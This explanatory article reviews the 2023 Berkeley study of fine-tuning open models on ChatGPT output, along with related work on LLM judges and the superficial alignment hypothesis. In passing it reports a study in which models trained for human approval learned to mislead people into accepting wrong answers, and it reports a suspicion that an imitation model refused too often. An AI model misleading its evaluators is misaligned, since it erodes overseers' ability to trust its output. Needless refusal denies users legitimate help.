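# "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs": Style and Substance in Fine-Tuning

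## Alpaca, Vicuna and the claim that ChatGPT could be copied cheaply

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) is a machine learning paper by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and Charlie Snell. Large language models (LLMs) are programs that generate text, and a proprietary LLM is one whose owner keeps its workings private and sells access to it. In the spring of 2023, several academic teams announced that they had come close to OpenAI's models by training a free model on those models' answers, for a few hundred dollars. The Berkeley group tested this claim and concluded that such copies had picked up ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge or skill.

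### Training on another model's answers

A language model begins with pre-training. Its developers have it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more probable. The 2023 copies started from LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, describe training the versions with 7 billion and 13 billion weights on one trillion tokens each, mostly web pages, with smaller shares of code, Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text and so may follow a question with another question instead of an answer.

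Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, here prompts paired with good responses. It gets the model to respond to a request instead of continuing the text. Good responses are expensive to write by hand, and in 2023 the best source of them was another developer's model.

OpenAI offered its models only through an API, an interface that takes in a prompt and sends back text. Customers could not see the weights or the training data. But they could keep the text, and that is enough for imitation, which works in three steps:

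1. Collect prompts, either from real users or by having a model invent them.
2. Record the responses of the model to be copied, the teacher.
3. Fine-tune another model, the student, to predict those responses token by token.

In the third step the student pays a penalty for every token of the teacher's response that it found improbable. For a prompt x and a response y₁, y₂, … the total penalty is

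L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the student's probability for the token that the teacher actually wrote. If the student gave that token a probability of one half, the penalty is 0.69; if it gave one in a hundred, 4.6. Training pushes the sum down. Nothing in the formula separates a token that carries a fact from one that carries a tone of voice.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of imitation in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, the conference version of the Berkeley paper. Local imitation copies the teacher on one task, such as answering questions about Wikipedia topics, using examples of that task. Broad-coverage imitation, the approach behind all the famous copies of 2023, aims to copy the teacher across everything it does, using a varied set of conversations. This is much harder because the student has to behave like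 the teacher on requests that don't appear in those conversations.

People now often call this distillation, a word that originally meant something more generous to the student. When Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced the term, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities over all possible answers. Their example is a picture of a BMW. A good image classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and that ratio carries information about how the teacher generalises. To make such small numbers count in training, they softened the teacher's output with a temperature T:

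qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the teacher's raw score for answer i, and a higher T spreads the probability more evenly across the answers.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a big network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. Another network of the smaller size, the student, also learned to match the big one's softened probabilities and made 74 errors. That closed 72 of the 79-error gap, or about 91%. When Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected a single bias term.

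Someone imitating a model from its text alone sees only the token chosen at each position, not the probabilities the model gave to all the possible tokens. Enough samples would eventually reveal those probabilities, but the student needs far more data to learn the same thing. So the success of distillation in 2015 was weak evidence that a modest number of ChatGPT transcripts would be enough to imitate ChatGPT.

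### Alpaca and Vicuna

Meta released LLaMA to researchers on 24 February 2023, and within about a week the weights had leaked to the public. On 13 March a Stanford group announced Alpaca. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on 52,000 examples from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation. (The teacher was therefore a relative of ChatGPT and not ChatGPT itself.)

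The Stanford group adapted its recipe from *Self-Instruct* (2022), which describes how a pre-trained model can invent tasks and solutions and then train on a filtered set of them. The group instead used a stronger outside model, text-davinci-003, to generate the data. They showed it samples from 175 human-written instructions and answers, asked it for similar ones, and recorded its answers. The data cost under $500. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs) and cost under $100.

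Five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and its teacher model, text-davinci-003, without knowing which was which. The prompts covered tasks such as email writing, social media and productivity tools. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. Taori and colleagues wrote that the result surprised them, and they conceded that the evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity. If the 179 comparisons are treated as independent, the result is compatible with a true win rate between about 43% and 58%. The choice of prompts matters more than the sample size, because drafting an email does not require much knowledge, so a weak model and a strong one can both do it acceptably.

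The announcement also lists Alpaca's faults. The model often made things up, "even compared to text-davinci-003", and said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974. Its answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because it was trained on the shorter answers of text-davinci-003, an early sign of how easily a model picks up another's style. The group restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to develop competing models, and later took down the public demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

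Researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and several other universities followed with Vicuna on 30 March. According to their announcement, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), they fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. Because people had already shared these conversations, the team did not need to query OpenAI. Training took a day on eight GPUs and cost around $300.

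That price covers only fine-tuning, since Meta had already paid to pre-train LLaMA. Running eight GPUs for a day uses roughly 190 GPU-hours, while LMSYS's comparison table lists 135,000 for pre-training LLaMA-13B. The Vicuna team therefore paid for about a seven-hundredth of the computation in their model.

LMSYS claimed in its headline that Vicuna had "90%* ChatGPT quality". To test this, it had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, generate 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, and score the answers out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Vicuna's total was 638 and ChatGPT's was 693, a ratio of 92%. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal or better on 45% of the questions. The asterisk led to a note describing the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific". LMSYS also warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code, and that Vicuna was poor at reasoning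 and could get facts wrong.

Another problem with the 92% is that even a weak model scores high on this scale. The untuned LLaMA-13B, which had no training in conversation and was easy to tell apart from ChatGPT, got 513 points when graded alongside Vicuna, or 74% of ChatGPT's total. (The comparison is rough because totals shifted with the opponent, and Vicuna's own ranged from 638 to 704.) The "90% of the quality" claim was based on a ratio of these grades, so it doesn't mean that Vicuna had nine-tenths of ChatGPT's ability.

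### Koala and the "no moat" essay

Berkeley researchers released Koala on 3 April 2023. All seven of its authors went on to write the critical paper in May, joined only by Charlie Snell, so most of the critics had built one of the copies themselves. According to the developers' model card, Koala too was a fine-tuned LLaMA for academic research only, subject to OpenAI's terms for the data.

Koala's developers had human raters compare it with ChatGPT. The best-known account of the result is in Patel and Ahmad (2023), *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, a leaked internal Google document that the two analysts published on 4 May. It gives Koala's training cost as $100 and reports that users preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. The heading above that entry says that real humans "can't tell the difference" between a 13-billion-weight open model and ChatGPT.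 The result doesn't show this, because "preferred or tied" counts every tie for Koala, ChatGPT still did slightly better, and a rater who likes two answers equally well can still tell them apart.

Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*, named the document's author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, and reported that it had circulated within the company in early April. Sernau thought Google and OpenAI had no moat, the investor Warren Buffett's term for a durable advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's business. He argued that outsiders now had a capable base model, and that anyone could fine-tune it for about $100 using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on to the weights instead of all of them. Hundreds of people were making improvements at once, and these built on one another. Sernau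 granted that Google's models still held a slight edge in quality, but wrote that the best open ones were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". He argued that closed models would soon have no advantage worth charging for, because customers would not pay for a restricted product when a free one was about as good.

Patel and Ahmad said in their introduction to Sernau's essay that they disagreed with it. Imitation was only part of Sernau's case, which also drew on cheaper hardware requirements and on open models that were not based on LLaMA. But his claim that quality had nearly converged relied heavily on Vicuna and Koala, and he used Vicuna's result even though he called its evaluation method "suspect". Gudibande and colleagues cite the essay as a sign of a growing belief in the industry, which they set out to test.

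### What raters prefer and what a model can do

Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala had all been evaluated with preference comparisons, in which a judge sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one or calls a tie. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. This method suits open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer, but the judge's choice can depend on anything that pleases them. Some of that is style, meaning length, layout, tone and word choice, which can change without making the answer more or less correct. The rest is substance, meaning factual accuracy and the ability to solve the task.

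Benchmarks with known answers measure substance more directly, because a confident tone earns nothing when a program checks the result. Four of them matter for the Berkeley experiment:

- Natural Questions asks for short facts, which the model must supply from memory. LLaMA-13B got 20% when it saw no examples first.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across the humanities, social sciences and sciences.
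- HumanEval asks for short Python programs and runs them against test cases; LLaMA-13B passed 16% on the first try.
- GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems in words, of which LLaMA-13B solved 18%.

Benchmarks have a weakness too, since they don't measure whether a model is pleasant or even usable in conversation. The Vicuna team thought this was the more serious failing, and in June 2023 they published a proper study of their own method. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 human judges, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, slightly more often than the humans agreed with one another (81%). This is good evidence that GPT-4 can predict what people like, but no evidence that what they like is correct.

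GPT-4 was an unreliable judge of correctness. It accepted incorrect answers to math questions in 14 of 20 trials. One question asked for the total price of some books, which was $280. GPT-4 got this right when asked to solve the problem itself, but as a judge it endorsed an answer of $295 and made an arithmetic error that supported it. Showing it a reference answer cut the failures to 3 in 20. Length could also sway judges. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating a list in other words, and two weaker judges, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1, preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Using one model to grade another has nonetheless become routine. *FairJudge* (2026) describes it as a practical evaluation method, with robustness still among the open problems.

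The same study has the most useful numbers on Vicuna, because the team ran both kinds of test on the same models. They also retrained Vicuna on a larger ShareGPT collection of 125,000 conversations and, separately, on a selection of 3,000.

| Model | Conversations used in fine-tuning | GPT-4's grade (out of 10) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 2.74 | 35.2 |
| Vicuna-7B, selected | 3,000 | 5.95 | 37.3 |
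| Vicuna-7B, all | 125,000 | 6.00 | 47.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 2.61 | 47.0 |
| Vicuna-13B, all | 125,000 | 6.39 | 52.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | not applicable | 7.94 | 70.0 |

Taking GPT-3.5 as the teacher, Vicuna-13B closed about 71% of the gap in GPT-4's grades but only about 22% of the gap on MMLU. Anyone looking only at the grades would have thought the copying was nearly done. The difference is even clearer in the 7-billion-weight models, where training on 3,000 conversations earned practically the same grade as training on 125,000, but the MMLU scores ended up ten points apart. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small, good dataset quickly teaches "a style preferred by GPT-4" without improving MMLU much. The comparison is imperfect, since they drew the 3,000 from conversations with GPT-4 and trained on them for five passes instead of three. The two base models also fit the pattern, as the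 larger one scored far higher on MMLU but got a slightly lower grade.

The full dataset did raise the smaller model's MMLU score, by twelve points. This gain in substance is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley paper from the month before, which reported no improvement on MMLU from similar data.

Zheng and colleagues published their Vicuna results in June, about two months after Sernau's document circulated within Google. The Alpaca and Vicuna announcements had given no scores on the four benchmarks. Their evidence was that raters approved of the copies about as much as the originals, or nearly as much. It was still unclear whether that approval reflected equal ability.

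## The Berkeley experiment: what ChatGPT's imitators learned

Gudibande and colleagues tested the same imitation models with both preference comparisons and benchmarks. They also trained the models themselves, so they could vary the amount of data or the base model and see how each score changed.

### The design

The team fine-tuned three base models: GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with 1.5 billion weights, and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion.

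For broad-coverage imitation, the Berkeley team assembled a dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, without querying ChatGPT. About 50,000 conversations came from ShareGPT, after the team removed duplicates and non-English text. It added 27,000 ChatGPT responses from a published corpus and 10,000 exchanges from public Discord servers. Training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. The largest was about 1/6,700 the size of the trillion-token dataset used to train LLaMA-13B.

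The team picked two tasks for local imitation. For the first, it showed ChatGPT five trivia questions at a time in the style of Natural Questions (one asks for the name of the bird in *The Lion King*) and had it write similar ones with answers, 6,000 in all. For the second, it had ChatGPT summarise 200,000 passages from a collection of Reddit posts. The summarising test used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, so the imitation model had to summarise a different kind of text from the one it was trained on.

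Seventy-one crowd workers then compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, seeing each pair of answers unlabelled and in random order. Three workers rated each prompt, and the majority decided. The ratings cost about $5,000. The team had sensibly excluded coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't reliably check them, but this removed an area in which ChatGPT was far ahead. GPT-4 also judged the same prompts.

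### Popular answers, flat scores

The crowd workers rated about 70% of the 13B model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. This figure counts ties together with wins, as Koala's did, and with 255 prompts its sampling error is roughly six points either way. Adding more imitation data barely changed it. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern but favored ChatGPT somewhat more.

On the benchmarks the picture was very different. Broad imitation failed to raise LLaMA-13B's score on MMLU, Natural Questions, HumanEval or GSM8K, and some scores fell below that of the untuned model. Local imitation did much better. The two can be put on one scale by asking how much of the teacher's lead the student made up:

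gap closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

On Natural Questions, LLaMA-13B initially scored 20% and ChatGPT scored 31%, a gap of 11 points. Local imitation raised LLaMA-13B's score to 27%, closing 7/11 of the gap, or 64%. Broad imitation lowered it from 20% to 15%, a change of −5/11 of the gap, or −45%. The table below shows the formula's results for all four comparisons that Gudibande and colleagues published. The summary scores are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

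| Student and test | Before | Broad | Local | ChatGPT | Gap closed, broad | Gap closed, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Natural Questions | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 | −50% | 36% |
| 13B, Natural Questions | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 | −45% | 64% |
| 7B, news summaries | 22.1 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 39.9 | 37% | 40% |
| 13B, news summaries | 27.3 | 30.7 | 33.6 | 39.9 | 27% | 50% |

The summarization results don't fit the headline finding well. Gudibande and colleagues write that the broad-coverage models "only improve slightly" on summaries, while targeted data "substantially" closes the gap with ChatGPT. But for the 7B model, broad imitation closed 37% of the gap and targeted imitation 40%, even though only about 4% of the ShareGPT queries they sampled asked for a summary. "Slightly" is fair for the 13B model on ROUGE-2, a stricter measure that counts shared pairs of adjacent words. There, broad imitation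 closed 5% of the gap and targeted imitation 33%. It is also unclear how much of the gain is substance. An untuned model often strays from the task, so a model that has learned only the form of a summary will share more words with the reference summary.

### What the students did pick up

To measure style, the team compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. ChatGPT's answers to a prompt vary, so the team used the similarity between two of them as a rough ceiling. The gap-closed formula also applies here, with that ceiling replacing the teacher's score.

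| Measure of style | Untuned LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Adds a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
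| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The imitation models matched ChatGPT's style almost completely. Matching its tone took the least data, and their use of lists kept increasing up to the largest amount of data tested.

In one example, the prompt asks how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both are ways of training a program by trial and error, but actor-critic methods add a critic, which makes learning steadier by estimating how promising a situation is. ChatGPT explains this mostly correctly. The imitation model's answer has the same layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but its list wrongly includes a separate critic for each action in standard REINFORCE, which has no critic. Gudibande and colleagues call the answer completely inaccurate, though its first sentence is not entirely wrong. A reader who didn't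 know the subject would have no way to tell which answer was more accurate.

Some of what the imitation models copied was useful. On prompts designed to draw out offensive text, they became less toxic as the amount of imitation data grew, because they learned to decline as ChatGPT does. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) found the same in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a study run at about the same time at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Training LLaMA-13B on ShareGPT conversations cut its rate of toxic output on another test from 82.6% to 2.5%. ChatGPT's rate was 27.7%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the imitation model had learned to refuse too often. Still, developers can make a model less toxic this way without paying anyone to write examples.

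### Can judges see past style?

Gudibande and colleagues explain the split between human ratings and benchmark scores by arguing that crowd workers without expertise or much time favor answers that sound right. Their experiment makes this plausible but doesn't test it, because nobody asked the workers to find errors and the benchmarks used different questions from the ones they compared answers on.

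Later experiments did test it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertively a model wrote and found, by comparing crowd workers' error reports with those of experts, that the workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that after models were trained by reinforcement learning to win human approval, people's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming, even though both tasks had checkable answers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators treated dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible.

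Model judges have the same weakness, and experimenters can measure it more precisely because a model can grade thousands of doctored answers. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, had four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic mark style, correctness and other qualities separately and give an overall verdict. Across the models they graded, the style mark correlated with the verdict at 0.999 and the correctness mark at 0.88. The researchers then edited the answers of the top-scoring model. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered its score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The edits aren't quite comparable, since one altered fact leaves most of an answer intact and sarcasm changes every sentence. But some of the altered facts turned "always" into "never", and a judge that gave much weight to correctness should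 have lowered the score further.

Formatting still sways more recent judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. He subtracted the share of verdicts for plain prose from the share for markdown, so a judge with no preference would score zero. GPT-4o scored 0.10, Llama 3.3 scored 0.40, and Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini 2.5 models scored between 0.68 and 0.76. Two human annotators who saw 30 of the pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time, which suggests that readability alone doesn't explain the higher scores. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), four general-purpose judges that graded research ideas were also sensitive to presentation and weak at telling good ideas from bad.

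Other results from 2026 are more encouraging. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between an answer's relative length and the verdict. On 350 comparisons with an objectively correct choice, GPT-4o chose correctly 67% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so 96% of the time. The study didn't test layout, and Soumik found that three of his five judges preferred padded answers, so style bias persists. But a strong judge in 2026 is much better able to catch a confident wrong answer than GPT-4 was in 2023.

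### Did the students really lose knowledge?

Style can also affect the benchmark scores. Natural Questions is scored by exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer matches one on a list, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. If the listed answer is "1995", then "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" is marked wrong. Fine-tuning on ChatGPT's long conversational answers could therefore lower the score without removing any facts from the model.

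The effect can be large. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) put 301 of these questions to text-davinci-003, the model that generated Alpaca's training data. Exact match counted 12.6% of its answers as correct, while human checkers accepted 71.4%. Adding 64 sample questions and answers to the prompt raised the exact-match score to 33.9% but the human score only to 75.8%, so most of the apparent improvement came from answering in the expected form. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) also found that matching answers against a list disagreed with human assessors and changed the ranking of the models.

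The Berkeley team guarded against this with a prompt that gave three sample answers and asked for answers of one or two words. That should have helped, but it is unclear how far this applies to the results table, whose caption calls the test zero-shot, meaning without samples. The untuned models' scores in that table, 17% and 20%, also match the 16.8% and 20.1% that Touvron and colleagues reported for LLaMA without samples. LLaMA-13B's score rose to 28.1% with five samples and 31.9% with 64.

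These numbers cast doubt on both parts of the Natural Questions result. Without fine-tuning, LLaMA-13B can beat the 27% it reached through local imitation, and even ChatGPT's 31%, if the prompt shows it what an answer should look like. So local imitation may have closed 64% of the gap largely by teaching the model to give short answers, and broad imitation may have widened it by 45% largely by teaching it to give long ones. Having people check the answers, as Kamalloo and colleagues did, would separate correctness from answer length.

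MMLU is a fairer test of broad imitation, because the Berkeley team simply took whichever answer letter the model found most probable, and wordiness can't lower that. Here the trouble is that other groups found gains where Berkeley found none. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on ShareGPT conversations, using a larger collection:

- MMLU rose from 42.3% to 49.3%, which closes 27% of the gap to ChatGPT.
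- School mathematics rose from 14.5% to 27.0%, closing 20%.
- Programming, with ten attempts allowed per problem, rose from 28.6% to 34.1%, closing 9%.
- A reading test in eleven languages fell from 43.2 to 30.5, probably because the conversations contained little besides English.

Part of the MMLU gain again comes from prompting, because Wang and colleagues showed the models no sample questions. With five sample questions, the untuned LLaMA-13B scores about 47% and Vicuna-13B scores 52%. That improvement is modest but real, so "no improvement on any benchmark" looks too strong. The Vicuna team made three passes over its data and the Berkeley team made one, which may account for some of the disagreement, but nobody has isolated the cause. All three groups' results still support the finding that broad imitation closed nearly all of the gap in style but only a small part of the gap in capability.

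Wang and colleagues replied to the Berkeley paper. They agreed that existing datasets left open models well short of ChatGPT, but thought imitation could improve them significantly if the data covered a wide enough range of skills.

### How much depends on the base model

Gudibande and colleagues concluded instead that developers should work on better base models. They argued that ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and that a small amount of imitation data could not make up for that. As evidence, they showed that scores rose steadily with the size of the student model but stayed flat as the amount of imitation data grew. The next section covers the view that fine-tuning mostly draws out what a model already knows.

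Gudibande and colleagues' size curve is weak support because it has only three points, and the smallest model, GPT-2, was four years older than LLaMA and came from another developer with different training data. Only the 7B and 13B models are closely comparable, since both are LLaMA models with equally long pre-training. The researchers acknowledge using size as a stand-in for quality.

Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by fine-tuning four base models of nearly the same size on the same mixture of human-written and GPT-written examples.

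| Base model | Pre-training tokens | MMLU after fine-tuning (%) | School mathematics after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 32.6 | 13.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 34.8 | 16.0 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 44.8 | 25.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 trillion | 49.2 | 37.0 |

With size and fine-tuning data held constant, the base model made a large difference, so the Berkeley group was right that it matters. That doesn't mean the base model fixes what a student can do on any particular task. In the same study, fine-tuning on 100,000 examples with written-out reasoning raised LLaMA-13B's score on school mathematics from 14.5% to 40.0%, above the 36.0% of an untuned LLaMA more than twice its size. This wasn't imitation, because the examples came from existing datasets with human-written reasoning, but it shows how far fine-tuning can improve a model when the data contains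 the relevant skill. The base model limits how good an all-round copy can get from ordinary chat logs, but it limits a single skill much less.

Gudibande and colleagues name three possible confounders. First, ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions in training. That would inflate its scores and exaggerate the gap, but it can't explain why the students' scores stayed flat. Second, the researchers used conversations that people happened to have posted, and more careful selection might have taught the students more. This is the more serious possibility, and Microsoft's Orca project pursued it within weeks. Third, they trained the students only on the teacher's text, so their results don't show whether reinforcement learning would work better, with the teacher grading the students' own attempts.

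### The preprint and the conference version

The May 2023 preprint of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* concludes in its abstract that "model imitation is a false promise". It says the gap between open and closed models can be bridged only with "an unwieldy amount of imitation data" or a better base model. Gudibande and colleagues presented a later version as a spotlight poster at ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference. Its conclusion first says that imitation is good for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic output, then that it falls short of its full promise "in many ways" and that more imitation data alone can't bridge the gap.

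The conference version also added experiments on GSM8K, where broad imitation again failed to help, and on the news summaries, where it did help. The softer abstract fits that evidence better, and it fits the Vicuna and Allen Institute results better still. Both versions advise building better base models and keep "False Promise" in the title.

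## LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The Berkeley group's advice to build better base models follows from a view of what fine-tuning can do. A week before the Berkeley preprint, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), a team mostly from Meta, named this view the superficial alignment hypothesis and tested it in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Alignment here means whatever developers do after pre-training to turn a model into an assistant. A base model has seen forum rants, poems and exam answers, and on this view it only needs to learn that users want the format of a helpful answer. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough.

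### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning the 65-billion-weight LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the answers were all in the same helpful style. The dataset had about 750,000 tokens, 1/200 the size of the Berkeley team's largest dataset. No other model supplied the answers, so LIMA is not an imitation model.

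For the test, crowd workers saw LIMA's answer to each of 300 prompts beside a rival's answer from April 2023.

| Rival | LIMA preferred | Tie | Rival preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

LIMA tied with or beat GPT-4 on 43% of the prompts. It also beat Alpaca 65B two to one. The team had made Alpaca 65B, an imitation model, by training LIMA's base model on Stanford's Alpaca data.

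Two further experiments seemed to support the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to the training set, which raised the share of excellent replies in live dialogue from 45.2% to 76.1%. They argued that 30 examples could only have drawn out an ability the model already had. They also fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on between 2,000 and 32,000 Stack Exchange answers, and found that ChatGPT's grades for the helpfulness of its replies stayed flat as the data grew.

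### What the Berkeley study adds and takes away

The Berkeley results fit the hypothesis well, since the student models' format changed far more than their benchmark scores. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* therefore endorses the view that a model's capabilities come mainly from pre-training, and that fine-tuning is a lightweight way to get the model to draw on what it learned in pre-training.

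But the same study weakens LIMA's evidence, which consists of ratings by crowd workers, the researchers themselves or another model. Berkeley's crowd workers gave similarly high ratings to imitation models that had far less knowledge than ChatGPT, so LIMA's 43% against GPT-4 on the same kind of test is little evidence of its knowledge. Zhou and colleagues would have had to compare LIMA's factual scores before and after fine-tuning to find out where its knowledge came from. LIMA's grades stayed flat with more data, but this is no better as evidence, because Vicuna's grades did the same while its MMLU score rose.

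Length may also explain part of LIMA's win over Alpaca. Zhou and colleagues discarded Stack Exchange answers shorter than 1,200 characters, whereas Alpaca was trained on short answers from text-davinci-003. *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning* describes a model trained on only the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca's data. With GPT-4 as judge, this model won 46.3% of its comparisons with a model trained on LIMA's carefully curated examples and lost 28.3%.

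In the Berkeley team's local imitation experiment, training on ChatGPT's trivia answers raised LLaMA's score on Natural Questions. This gain is evidence against the hypothesis if LLaMA learned new facts from ChatGPT, but Zhou and colleagues would expect it if LLaMA only got better at retrieving facts it had already learned, or at stating them briefly. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the team didn't check which answers LLaMA had learned before fine-tuning.

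In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) made that check on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They asked it each question with ten different sets of sample questions, collected 17 answers each time, and called the fact unknown if the right answer never came up. They then fine-tuned the model on a natural mixture of known and unknown facts and tested it on other facts. It correctly answered 98.0% of the questions it had always got right as a base model, 67.6% of those it had sometimes got right, and 1.8% of the unknown ones. Most of the Berkeley gain probably came from known facts too, but this is only an inference from another model. Some of ChatGPT's trivia answers may also have matched answers in the Berkeley test, which Gekhman and colleagues ruled out in theirs.

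### The same budget spent on mathematics

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with known answers. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They made the same comparison with multi-step questions, such as which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. GPT-4o judged the answers using LIMA's judging prompt.

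| Test | Measure | LIMA-tuned | Task-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Correct | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| School mathematics | Preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | Correct | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions | Preferred by GPT-4o | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-tuned model's answers on 84.4% of the problems, although that model solved only 14.7% of them and the task-tuned model solved 46.5%. The task-tuned model was therefore right and the LIMA-tuned model wrong on at least 31.8% of the problems. Since GPT-4o failed to prefer the LIMA-tuned answer on only 15.6%, it chose a wrong answer over a right one on at least 16%. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot style of the LIMA-tuned answers. On the multi-step questions the judge's preferences did follow accuracy, so a win rate is not always misleading,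 but nobody could tell whether it was without the known answers.

The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after 100 training examples, which is consistent with the hypothesis. Reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to the full 7,500 problems, and the overall score rose roughly as a power of the number of examples. A similar trend appeared on a newer set of problems written to detect models that had memorised GSM8K.

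Raghavendra and colleagues called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Their results make a strong case that training on 1,000 varied examples doesn't bring a model to its best performance. It is less clear whether the extra training created a new ability or taught the model to apply one it already had, and they allow for both.

Their test of new facts bears more directly on the knowledge half of the hypothesis. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, where Llama-3 8B's training data ends, and wrote a direct question and a companion question about each. For example, one direct question was which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and its companion was who that artist's father is. They fine-tuned models on the events and the direct questions, so only the companion questions test whether a model can use what it has learned. Fine-tuning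 raised the base model's score on the companion questions from 12% to 37%, and the score of a copy already trained on multi-step questions from 27% to 55%.

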